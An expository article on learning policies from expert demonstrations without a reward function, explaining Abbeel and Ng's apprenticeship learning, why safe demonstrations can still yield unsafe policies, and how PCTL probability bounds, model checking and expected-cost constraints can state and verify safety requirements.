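# Learning policies from demonstrations under safety constraints when no reward function is given

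## Learning a task from demonstrations when no reward is given

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, learns a task by watching an expert perform it. In standard reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every situation, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns a high total. For many tasks, nobody can write that rule down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance to pedestrians and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could assign a weight to each of these factors. They call learning from an expert in this situation apprenticeship learning.

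One way to learn a task from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert directly by fitting a function from recorded states to recorded actions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that a small error takes the agent to states the expert never visited, where it makes further errors, and that limiting these errors takes a great deal of data. The other way, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is to infer what the expert was trying to achieve and then plan how to achieve it. IRL now works at large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%.

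For safety, a designer may also want the chance of entering any unsafe state, such as a collision or a fall, to stay below a stated limit. Demonstrations of how to do the task may contain very little information about how it can go wrong. An agent can match perfectly safe demonstrations, by the measure that the standard method uses, and still be dangerous.

### A decision model with the reward left out

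A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. The discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The error tolerances below only make sense relative to this scale.

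A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which states follow one another with fixed probabilities. The chance that the agent reaches an unsafe state is a property of this chain, so anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute it without knowing the reward. Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function. The learner has the states, actions and transition probabilities of the MDP\R, along with some recordings of an expert.

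For example, a delivery robot starts at a gate, with discount factor γ = 0.9. If it goes straight along a ditch, one step later it is at the depot with probability 0.9 and in the ditch with probability 0.1. If it detours through a yard, it takes one extra step but always reaches the depot. Once the robot is in the depot or the ditch, it stays there forever. The table gives the expected discounted number of steps the robot spends in each place.

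| Policy | Gate | Yard | Depot | Ditch | Chance of the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Detour | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0% |

The depot figure for the straight route is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. For the detour it is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The two figures are equal because the chance of success on the straight route happens to equal the discount for one step of delay, 0.9.

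Each row of visit counts is, in effect, an occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon define it for state-action pairs as ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summing over all times t. The entries add up to 1/(1−γ), here 10. Some researchers, among them Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, multiply by 1−γ so that they add up to 1. A set of non-negative numbers is a valid occupancy measure exactly when the flow balances in every state s:

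Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ P(s|s′,a) ρ(s′,a)

The left side is the total for the state. On the right, p₀(s) is the chance of starting there, and the sum counts discounted arrivals from all states. For the depot under the straight policy, the right side is 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 8.1) = 8.1, which matches the left. Policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, so a learner that matched the expert's whole occupancy measure would also match the expert's policy.

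Apprenticeship learning settles for less. It describes each state by k known features φ(s), each a number between 0 and 1, and assumes that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of them, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. In a driving task the features might record whether the car has just hit something and which lane it is in. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals

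μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

and, since the reward is linear, the value of a policy is simply w*·μ(π). For the robot, take "at the depot" and "in the ditch" as the two features. The straight route then has μ = (8.1, 0.9) and the detour has μ = (8.1, 0). If the depot is the only feature, the two routes have the same feature expectations, and no method that works from those numbers can tell them apart.

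### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the inverse problem in the form that later work adopted: given a model and an optimal policy, find the reward function that the policy optimises. There are always many such functions. When the reward R depends only on the state, the observed policy's values are V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy and γ is the discount factor. The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve on it, which means P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state and for every action a, where P_a is the transition matrix under a. These conditions are linear in R with no constant term, so any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of any two solutions. R = 0 is always a solution because every policy is optimal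 when there is no reward. Ng and Russell call this multiplicity of solutions degeneracy and treat it as the key issue in all three of their algorithms.

The robot example shows how little a demonstration can reveal about the reward. Suppose the expert takes the detour. Both routes collect 8.1 at the depot, so only the ditch weight affects which route scores higher, and any reward with a ditch weight of zero or below fits the behaviour. The depot weight can take any value, so a penalty for being at the depot explains the delivery as well as a bonus does.

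Shaping produces a less obvious family of equivalent rewards. For any bounded function Φ of the state, adding Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for each move from s to s′ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The added terms cancel along a run, so the discounted total changes only by Φ(s₀), the value of Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence. Kang considers a common variant of the problem in which the expert acts with some randomness and better actions are exponentially more likely, and proves that two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a shaping term. The learner therefore cannot distinguish such rewards, however much data it has. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed how to resolve this ambiguity for the same variant, but their method needs demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

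If the agent only has to imitate the expert in the environment where the expert was recorded, it often doesn't matter which of several equivalent rewards it infers. It can matter a lot once the transition probabilities change because, as Rawat and Rust point out, rewards that were equivalent in the old environment can lead to different behaviour in the new one. A robot that takes an inferred reward to a new site may do things there that its expert never would.

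Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, picking one that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. A linear program can find this reward. Rawat and Rust report a later objection by Ziebart and colleagues, who argued that such margin methods assume the expert clearly outperforms other policies under a single reward, while real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and features miss things that the expert cared about. Maximum entropy methods address this by choosing, from all the policies that match the expert's feature expectations, the one that assumes the least beyond that match. Abbeel and Ng kept the margin but no longer tried to recover the right reward.

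### The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng

The learner first estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded runs. The expert does not have to be optimal. The rest of the procedure repeats in a loop.

1. Pick any policy π⁰ and compute its feature expectations μ⁰.
2. Find the weight vector w, of Euclidean length at most 1, that makes the smallest of the gaps w·(μ_E − μʲ) as large as possible, where j runs over all the policies found so far. Let t be that smallest gap.
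3. If t ≤ ε, stop. The tolerance ε is the designer's choice.
4. Otherwise, treat w·φ as the reward and compute an optimal policy for it with any standard MDP solver.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. Its guess at the expert's reward is the one under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. Step 4 then removes that advantage, because the optimal policy for the guessed reward does at least as well under it as the expert. The next guess must be a different reward under which the expert still outperforms every policy on the list.

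Each policy can be pictured as a point in a space with k dimensions, and the points found so far span a convex region. The number t is the distance from the expert's point to that region, and w points from the nearest spot in the region towards the expert. Finding t and w means solving the same quadratic program that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which needs no quadratic solver. It keeps a single running point and moves it each time to the place closest to the expert's point on the line towards the newest policy. On their test grids, it converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

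Suppose the loop runs on the robot with both features, the expert takes the detour, and π⁰ is the straight route. The difference μ_E − μ⁰ is (0, −0.9), so the first weight vector is (0, −1) and t is 0.9. The optimal policy for "avoid the ditch" is the detour, whose feature expectations equal the expert's, so t is 0 on the next pass. The agent now behaves exactly like the expert, even though its reward gives no credit for reaching the depot. If the depot is the only feature, the loop stops at the first test because t is already 0, and the learner keeps the straight route with its 10% chance of entering the ditch.

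The loop returns a list of policies. For every allowed reward, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert, but which one depends on the unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. A person can look through the policies and choose one, as in their driving experiments. Or the learner can find the point of the convex region closest to μ_E and mix the policies with the corresponding weights λᵢ. The agent then draws one policy at the start of each run, with probabilities λᵢ, and follows it to the end. By linearity, the mixture has feature expectations Σλᵢμⁱ. A mixture of at most k+1 policies is always enough.

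Mixing policies requires care when safety matters. If a mixture chooses at the start of each run between a policy with a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state, used 90% of the time, and one with a 60% chance, used 10% of the time, the overall chance is 6.9%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a 60% chance is tolerable in one run out of ten.

### Close features imply close performance

The learner never finds out w*, so its guarantee has to hold for all the weights at once. It takes one line. Suppose the final policy π̃ satisfies ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε. Then for any allowed w,

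|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second uses the limit on the weights, since a vector whose absolute entries add up to at most 1 also has Euclidean length at most 1. If the policy's feature totals are near the expert's, its value is near the expert's under every reward in the class, including the true one. This holds even if the reward guessed in step 2 is wrong, so the degeneracy that concerned Ng and Russell does no harm here. If the features can't fully express the true reward, the loss grows in proportion to the largest amount of reward they leave out. This loss is small if they miss only a slight preference for the middle lane, but the guarantee can be worthless if they miss the penalty for a crash.

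Abbeel and Ng bound the number of rounds the loop needs. When the learner optimises for the direction w = μ_E − μ̄, where μ̄ is its current nearest point, the new policy scores at least as high in that direction as the expert. The line from μ̄ to the new point therefore passes closer to μ_E than μ̄ is. While the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √(k/(k + (1−γ)²ε²)). The distance starts at √k/(1−γ) or less, so the number of rounds is at most of the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)). For k = 4, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the factor is 0.99875, the starting distance is at most 200, and about 2,400 rounds suffice. The loop is much faster in practice. In their experiments on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features, 30 rounds brought the distance close to zero.

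The other cost is in demonstrations, because μ_E is only an estimate. Abbeel and Ng prove that with probability at least 1−δ the final policy performs within ε of the expert or better, provided the number of recorded runs m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof splits ε equally between the estimate and the loop. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its mean, limits the chance of a large error in any one feature. Adding these chances over all k features gives the factor 2k inside the logarithm. With k = 4, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8/(0.1)² = 800 and the second is log 160 ≈ 5.075, so about 4,060 demonstrations are enough. A tolerance of 10 is a tenth of the largest total that a feature can reach. Tightening it to 1 multiplies the count by a hundred, to about 406,000.

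These are worst-case numbers, and the driving experiment shows that the numbers in practice can be much lower. For each of five driving styles, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes, producing a single run of 1,200 samples. After 30 rounds of learning, a policy chosen by eye for each style recognisably imitated the demonstration. In the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, the collision feature was 0.0000 for the demonstrator and 0.0001 for the learner, on a scale where the figures for the car's position across the road add up to 1. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, it was 0.1167 for the demonstrator and slightly higher, at 0.1332, for the learner. The method copies dangerous driving as readily as careful driving.

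### Safe demonstrations, unsafe policy

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives a small example of an expert that is unsafe without being malicious. An agent starts in the upper-left corner of an 8 × 8 grid and has to reach the lower-right corner. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random instead. Some of the cells are unsafe. Four features describe each cell, based on its distance from the two cells with the highest reward and the two with the lowest. The expert follows the optimal policy for the true reward, which has a 24.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

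Zhou and Li ran the apprenticeship learning algorithm on 10,000 demonstrations from this expert, all of which reached the goal area without passing through an unsafe cell. They computed an unsafe probability of 82.6% for the resulting policy. The inferred reward was high around the goal and nearly flat elsewhere, so unsafe cells had much the same reward as their neighbours and the agent walked through them.

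The learner had 10,000 demonstrations, so a shortage of data is not the explanation. The experiments used four features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, and 4,060 demonstrations suffice in that case, as worked out above. But the theorem assumes that the demonstrations are a fair sample of what the expert does, and these can hardly have been. If each were an independent 64-step run of a policy with a 24.6% probability of being unsafe, the chance that all 10,000 were safe would be 0.754 to the power 10,000, or about one in 10¹²²⁶. Either somebody kept only the successful runs, or the recordings ended when the expert reached the goal, which left fewer than 64 steps in which something unsafe could happen.

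Zhou and Li stress this lack of failures. Human experts tend to show how a task works and not how it fails, often because a failure would wreck the equipment. Missing failures do not always mislead the learner. In the robot example, an expert might take the straight route and keep only the runs that reach the depot. The recorded feature expectations would then be (9, 0), whereas including every run would give (8.1, 0.9). If the ditch is a feature, the learner tries to match its recorded total of zero and takes the detour, which is safer than the expert's actual route. If the depot is the only feature, the same recordings give no reason to prefer either route. Missing failures cause harm when the learner's features do not distinguish dangerous places from the ones next to them.

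The choice of features therefore matters a great deal, and the literature largely agrees on this. Ho and Ermon note that apprenticeship learning generally fails to produce expert-like behaviour when its class of rewards is too narrow, which is common with linear features unless they are designed very carefully. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) acknowledges that, without privileged information, nobody can generally ensure that a set of features contains the expert's reward, so its learner builds features from data instead. Its experiments suggest that this can work for imitation, but features learned this way may still leave out a danger that never occurs in the data.

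In the 8 × 8 grid, though, the features were good enough. They measured distance from the lowest-reward cells, and Zhou and Li later used extra information from a model checker to find weights on the same four features that do mark the unsafe region. The problem was the weights that plain apprenticeship learning inferred. Those weights met the algorithm's criterion, so it did not search for others.

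The expert's own behavior can also be unsafe. The expert in the grid has an unsafe probability of 24.6%, so if the designer accepts at most 20%, even a perfect copy would fail. Zhou and Li add that the limit may change after the learning is over, so a policy that was acceptable when the expert gave the demonstrations may not stay so. The learned policy's unsafe probability is 82.6%, and the 58 percentage points above the expert's figure came from the learning. Better imitation could remove only those 58 points.

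Zhou and Li also found unsafe learned policies in two standard control problems, even though none of the 2,000 demonstrations for each problem violated the safety requirements. In cart-pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the learned policy had a 49.1% probability of letting the pole tilt by 20° or more while the cart was at least 0.3 units from its central position. In mountain-car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the probability of breaking a speed limit near the edges was 69.2%. The mountain-car figure is weaker evidence because the algorithm had not reached its tolerance after 50 rounds, so the imitation was unfinished. Both percentages also come from models that Zhou and Li estimated from samples, since they treated the real dynamics as unknown. The grid figures don't have this limitation because the model is the whole environment.

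### When closeness does limit the unsafe probability

Matching features can keep an agent safe, under conditions that are easy to state and hard to meet. Suppose one of the features is 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, and write μ_u for its expected discounted total. A run that enters an unsafe state within H steps adds at least γᴴ to that total. If the learned policy is within ε of the expert, it follows that

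P(unsafe within H steps) ≤ μ_u(π̃)/γᴴ ≤ (μ_u(π_E) + ε)/γᴴ

For γ = 0.99 and H = 64, γᴴ is about 0.526. If the expert never enters an unsafe state, then μ_u(π_E) = 0, and guaranteeing an unsafe probability of at most 5% requires ε ≤ 0.05 × 0.526, or about 0.026. With ε = 10, the upper bound on that probability is about 19, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The tolerance ε can be large compared with the change in μ_u that unsafe behavior causes. A policy that crosses an unsafe cell exactly once in every run has an unsafe probability of 100% but changes μ_u by at most 1, so a learner with a tolerance of 10 counts it as a close match. Even ε = 1 can be too large. In the robot example, the two routes are only 0.9 apart, so the loop would stop at its first test and keep the straight route, although the ditch is a feature and the expert always avoids it. If the features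 contain no marker for unsafe states, or only an imprecise one such as distance, the inequality has no μ_u to bound and no value of ε helps.

A designer could add the marker and lower the tolerance. At ε = 0.026, with the other settings unchanged, the sufficient number of demonstrations rises from about 4,060 to nearly 600 million. That count is too high for an expert who hardly ever enters an unsafe state, because the total for the marker then varies far less from run to run than the theorem allows for. But the algorithm uses one tolerance for all features, so the learner would have to match the expert's choice of lane as precisely as the expert's record of collisions.

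## How to state the safety requirement

A designer can keep an agent safe by setting an explicit limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state and checking each policy against it, rather than relying on close imitation. A requirement such as "The robot should rarely end up in the ditch" is too vague to check. The designer has to decide which states count as unsafe, how many steps the limit covers, where the agent starts and how large the probability may be. Changing any one of these choices can change whether the same policy passes.

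### A requirement that a program can check

Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) is a formal language for requirements of this kind. Some of its formulas are true or false in a single state. The simplest is a label such as "unsafe", and "not" and "and" build larger ones. Other formulas are true or false of a whole run. Safety requirements mostly need the bounded until, written a U≤t b, which is true of a run if b becomes true within t steps and a holds at every step before then. Finally, P≤p*[…] is true in a state if the runs that start there satisfy the formula in the brackets with a total probability of at most p*. Zhou and Li write the requirement for their 8 × 8 grid, with t = 64, in the form

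P≤p*[ true U≤t unsafe ]

"True" holds in every state, so it puts no condition on the steps before the unsafe state. The formula means that the probability of entering an unsafe state within t steps is at most p*. Many papers shorten "true U≤t" to F≤t, for "finally", and write G≤t for "at every step up to t". With ¬ for "not", P≤0.05[F≤t unsafe] and P≥0.95[G≤t ¬unsafe] are the same requirement. A designer can also include the task in the requirement. For example, P≥0.9[¬ditch U≤20 depot] requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot reaches the depot within 20 steps without going into the ditch first.

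Papers differ in which policies the bound has to cover. Zhou and Li check the Markov chain that one learned policy produces. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, define the same formula so that the bound must hold under every possible policy. By that standard, an environment fails if any possible policy would drive the agent into the ditch, even if the learned policy avoids it. Zhou and Li's approach is the right one for judging a single learned policy.

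### Computing the unsafe probability

Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a university lecture, gives the method for a Markov chain: make every unsafe state absorbing, so that a run that enters one stays there, and then multiply by the transition matrix once for each step. Written out state by state, let xₙ(s) be the probability of entering an unsafe state within n steps from s under policy π. Then x₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and

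xₙ₊₁(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise Σₛ′ P_π(s′|s) xₙ(s′)

To get from a safe state to an unsafe one within n + 1 steps, the agent must move to some state s′ and then reach an unsafe state within the remaining n steps. The calculation starts with no steps left and works backward.

Suppose the delivery robot follows a narrow path beside the ditch. At each step on the path, it reaches the depot with probability 0.5, stays on the path with probability 0.3 and slips onto the verge with probability 0.2. From the verge, it gets back to the path with probability 0.6 and falls into the ditch with probability 0.4. Only the ditch is unsafe, and the robot stays in the ditch or at the depot once it gets there.

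| Steps left | Path | Verge | Ditch | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.448 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.462 | 1 | 0 |
| No limit | 0.138 | 0.483 | 1 | 0 |

The path entry for three steps is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.104. The last row gives the limit of the values as the number of steps grows. Pranger computes it directly by solving a system of linear equations, one for each state.

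The calculation is fast for small models. In Zhou and Li's tests, PRISM, a widely used model checker, took an average of 1.4 seconds on a grid with 64 states and 3.1 seconds on one with 1,024. If a policy fails, other tools can produce a counterexample, a set of paths into unsafe states whose total probability exceeds the bound. The result is only as accurate as the transition probabilities. If those are unknown, testers have to estimate the unsafe probability from runs of the policy.

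### Which states to label, and who does it

Designers often define labels by a condition on measured quantities. In the mountain-car problem, Zhou and Li count a state as unsafe if the car is within 0.1 of either edge and moving towards it at a speed of 0.04 or more. A label can depend only on the current state, so the state must contain everything the rule depends on. For the rule "don't cross the yard twice", for example, the robot's state must include whether it has already crossed. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention the usual method for more complicated rules, which is to run a small automaton alongside the MDP and combine the two into one larger model.

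Failing to label an unsafe state is a worse mistake than labeling a safe state as unsafe. A missing label can only lower a policy's computed unsafe probability, so an unsafe policy may pass. If the designer forgets to label the ditch, the recursion gives 0% for every policy, including one that drives straight in. An extra label can only raise the computed probability, which may reduce performance or make the requirement impossible to meet. If the designer labels the verge as well as the ditch, the figure for three steps from the path rises from 10.4% to 27.8%, and a policy that would have met a 15% bound now fails.

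Ji and Filieri build part of this asymmetry into their system. Their agent explores an unknown environment and finds out that a state is unsafe only by entering it. The system groups the states seen so far into boxes. Every state known to be unsafe must lie in an unsafe box, and a limited fraction of safe states may lie there too. The system is therefore cautious around dangers the agent has already met, but it treats every state without an unsafe label as safe. That default would be a poor fit for learning from a careful expert, whose recordings may contain no unsafe states to label. Some methods try to infer the missing labels from what demonstrators avoid.

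An expert who cannot write down a rule may still be able to judge examples. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022) give an expert a set of states, a probability threshold and a number of steps. The expert marks a state as dangerous if they believe the system will reach a dangerous situation from it within that many steps with at least that probability, and as safe otherwise. The algorithm, Learn-pCTL, searches for a PCTL formula that is true in all the states marked safe and in none of those marked dangerous. It starts with very general conditions, makes them more specific one piece at a time and runs a model checker on each candidate. When a candidate is false in a state marked safe, the search also drops all its more specific versions, because they would be false there too.

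Rens and colleagues tested this on an invented chemical warehouse with six objects, where rubidium explodes on contact with water and each attempt to move an object succeeds 90% of the time. In one test, a state was safe if the system could get a rubidium container on top of a separator on top of a water container within three steps with probability at least 0.9. Learn-pCTL recovered this rule with as few as four safe examples and no dangerous ones. It did much worse when the true rule contained an "or", which its formulas cannot express. With eight safe examples alone, it found only uninformative formulas, and with at least four dangerous examples added, it found none.

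These tests are weak evidence of how the method would perform with a human expert, since the labels were derived from the target rule and contained no mistakes. A real expert would have to judge probabilities several steps ahead. Learn-pCTL accepts only formulas that fit every example, so a single wrong label can rule out the correct formula. It also takes the threshold and the number of steps as given. In the experiments, a state satisfied a formula if some policy could achieve the stated probability. Checking a learned policy requires a version for one known policy, which Rens and colleagues describe but did not test. A later paper, *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, allows "or" by learning combinations of formulas in a related logic. Its examples are whole Markov chains labelled positive or negative.

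### How many steps, and from where

A small risk at each step adds up over a run. An agent with a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state at each step has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, chance of doing so within 64 steps. Over 200 steps, the length of a full cart-pole run, the chance is 87%. To keep the total risk below 5% over 64 steps, the risk at each step must stay below about 0.08%.

With no limit on the number of steps, even a tiny constant risk per step eventually leads to an unsafe state. An unlimited requirement therefore makes sense only if the agent can reach places where the risk is zero or keeps shrinking. The robot can, because it is safe once it gets to the depot. If it starts on the path, its probability of reaching an unsafe state never exceeds 13.8%, no matter how long it runs. The step limit t still matters when this probability is close to the bound. The same policy meets a 10% bound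 over two steps but breaks it over three. If a designer sets t shorter than the agent's real working time, the requirement doesn't cover the later risk.

A PCTL formula can be true in one starting state and false in another, so the requirement also has to specify where runs begin. Many papers assume a single initial state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that this loses no generality, because one can add an artificial initial state whose only action draws the real one at random. This action uses up one step, and the bound then applies to the average over starting states, which can be low even when one of them is dangerous. If the robot begins on the path in 95% of runs and on the verge in the other 5%, its unsafe probability over two real steps is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 40% = 9.6%. That meets a 10% bound, although 40% of the runs from the verge end in the ditch. A designer who wants every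 start to be safe can require the formula to hold in each starting state, which needs no extra computation because the recursion gives the probabilities for all states at once.

### Choosing the bound and checking that it is feasible

The bound p* usually applies to one run, but an agent may make many runs. With an unsafe probability of 5% per run, the chance of at least one unsafe run in 100 independent runs is 99.4%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a bound of about 0.05% per run.

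A stricter bound may be impossible to meet. Before settling on p*, a designer can compute the lowest unsafe probability that any policy can reach. The recursion is the one above, except that in each safe state it picks the action with the smallest result:

mₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) mₙ(s′)

As before, m is 1 in unsafe states, and m₀ is 0 everywhere else. If mₜ in the starting state is above p*, no policy can satisfy the requirement, so changing the learning method or collecting more demonstrations won't help.

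Suppose the robot can also creep along the path, which takes it to the depot with probability 0.3, keeps it on the path with probability 0.65 and puts it on the verge with probability 0.05. Starting from the path, the lowest probability of becoming unsafe is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% over two steps and 0.65 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 3.3% over three steps. A policy can therefore meet a 5% bound over three steps, but not a 3% bound.

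When t is fixed, the calculation is exact after t rounds. When the number of steps has no limit, it approaches the answer from below, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that stopping early can give a poor approximation. For the robot, five rounds give 4.8%, which is below the true minimum of 6.25% and makes a 5% bound look feasible when it isn't. They therefore use versions of the algorithm that produce an upper bound. An upper bound can easily be verified by guessing a value for every safe state and applying the recursion once. If no value rises, the guesses are at or above the true minimum everywhere. For the robot, guesses of 7% on the path and 45% on the verge become 6.8% and 44.2%, so a 7% bound is certainly feasible.

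The check can pass even when the learner cannot meet the bound. Over a fixed number of steps, the safest action may depend on how many steps remain, but Zhou and Li's learner considers only policies that always take the same action in a given state. A feasible bound may also be too strict for the task to be done. Zhou and Li computed the safest policies for their two control problems, and both had an unsafe probability of 0.0%. The safest cart-pole policy kept the pole up for 8 steps on average, compared with 165 for the policy from ordinary apprenticeship learning. It let the pole fall without moving the cart far from the centre. This met the requirement because a tilted pole counted as unsafe only when the cart was also off-centre. The safest mountain-car policy stayed at the bottom of the valley.

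### Probability bounds and expected-cost limits

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits an expected cost instead of a probability. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost c(s,a) for each state and action and a limit d. A policy is acceptable if

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d

and the usual aim is to find the acceptable policy with the highest expected reward. The limit does not involve the reward, so a learner without one can use it too. An obvious choice of cost is 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. With no discounting, the expected cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps, which can rank policies differently from the unsafe probability.

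| Policy | Runs that enter an unsafe state | Unsafe steps in such a run | Expected cost | Cost limit of 0.45 | Probability bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | Breaks it | Meets it |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | Meets it | Breaks it |

Which policy is safer depends on the kind of harm. If the unsafe state is a room with high radiation, the dose grows with time, so the expected number of steps in that state is a sensible measure. If the unsafe state is a fall off a roof, one step is as bad as ten, so policy B is eight times as dangerous as policy A.

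An average can also hide a few very bad runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25. They then ran five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with that limit. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Eight of the nine policies they report also broke the ordinary limit on average cost, so averaging did not hide most of these failures. The exception, trained with constrained policy optimisation, met the limit with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about single actions, which can be unsafe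 even when the policy stays within its expected budget.

A limit on expected total cost is equivalent to a limit on the probability of becoming unsafe if the cost is 1 on first entering an unsafe state and 0 at all other times. If unsafe states are absorbing, a run can enter only once, so its total cost is 1 if it becomes unsafe and 0 if it doesn't. The expected total cost is then the probability of becoming unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) uses a CMDP of this type. Episodes end on reaching an unsafe state, the cost counts visits to unsafe states without discounting, and some policy can meet the limit.

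With discounting, the expected cost no longer equals the probability of entering an unsafe state. If γ = 0.99, an entry at step 64 adds only about 0.53 to the cost, so a policy that enters an unsafe state at that step in 9% of runs has an expected cost of 0.047 and meets a limit of 0.05. To guarantee that at most 5% of runs become unsafe within 64 steps, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.026, the same value as the tolerance ε when a feature marks the unsafe states. That limit is too strict for policies that fail early, since it rejects one that enters an unsafe state at the first step in only 3% of runs.

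Discounting also changes the scale of the limit. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost, and that many tasks state it as an undiscounted total for the episode. For example, if the limit is 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, a policy that reaches it at an even rate has a discounted total of only 2.5 at γ = 0.99. An algorithm that applied the limit of 25 to the discounted total would allow ten times as much cost as the designer intended.

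A designer can also guarantee a probability bound by assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability that a run is unsafe, so limiting that number to 0.1 keeps the probability at or below 10%. But policy A would far exceed this limit, even though its unsafe probability is only 5%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost can imply a probability bound without being equivalent to it. They extended a training method for cost limits so that it also accepts functions of the whole run. One such function equals the required probability of safety, minus 1 if the whole run is safe. Its expected value is at most zero exactly when the policy meets the probability bound.

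### Several bounds and nested requirements

A safety requirement with one label for all unsafe states and one bound treats a scratched bumper the same as a collision with a pedestrian. In *SC2* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli compared several kinds of safety requirement. The simplest, after a limit on expected cost, is an avoidance constraint, which bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. A designer can combine several avoidance constraints, each with its own label and bound, to allow, for example, a 10% chance of a scratch but only a 0.1% chance of hitting someone. The researchers knew of no earlier method of restricting an agent's actions that strictly guaranteed such a combination while the agent learned to maximise a reward.

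Their own method covers these combinations and also requirements in which one probability sits inside another. The example they test is

P≥q[ G P≥0.6[ G ¬unsafe ] ]

The inner part is true in states from which the agent has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. The whole formula is true if, with probability at least q, the agent never leaves these states. The paper suggests that a person might want to take over in the remaining states, where the chance of staying safe is below 60% even if no accident has happened yet.

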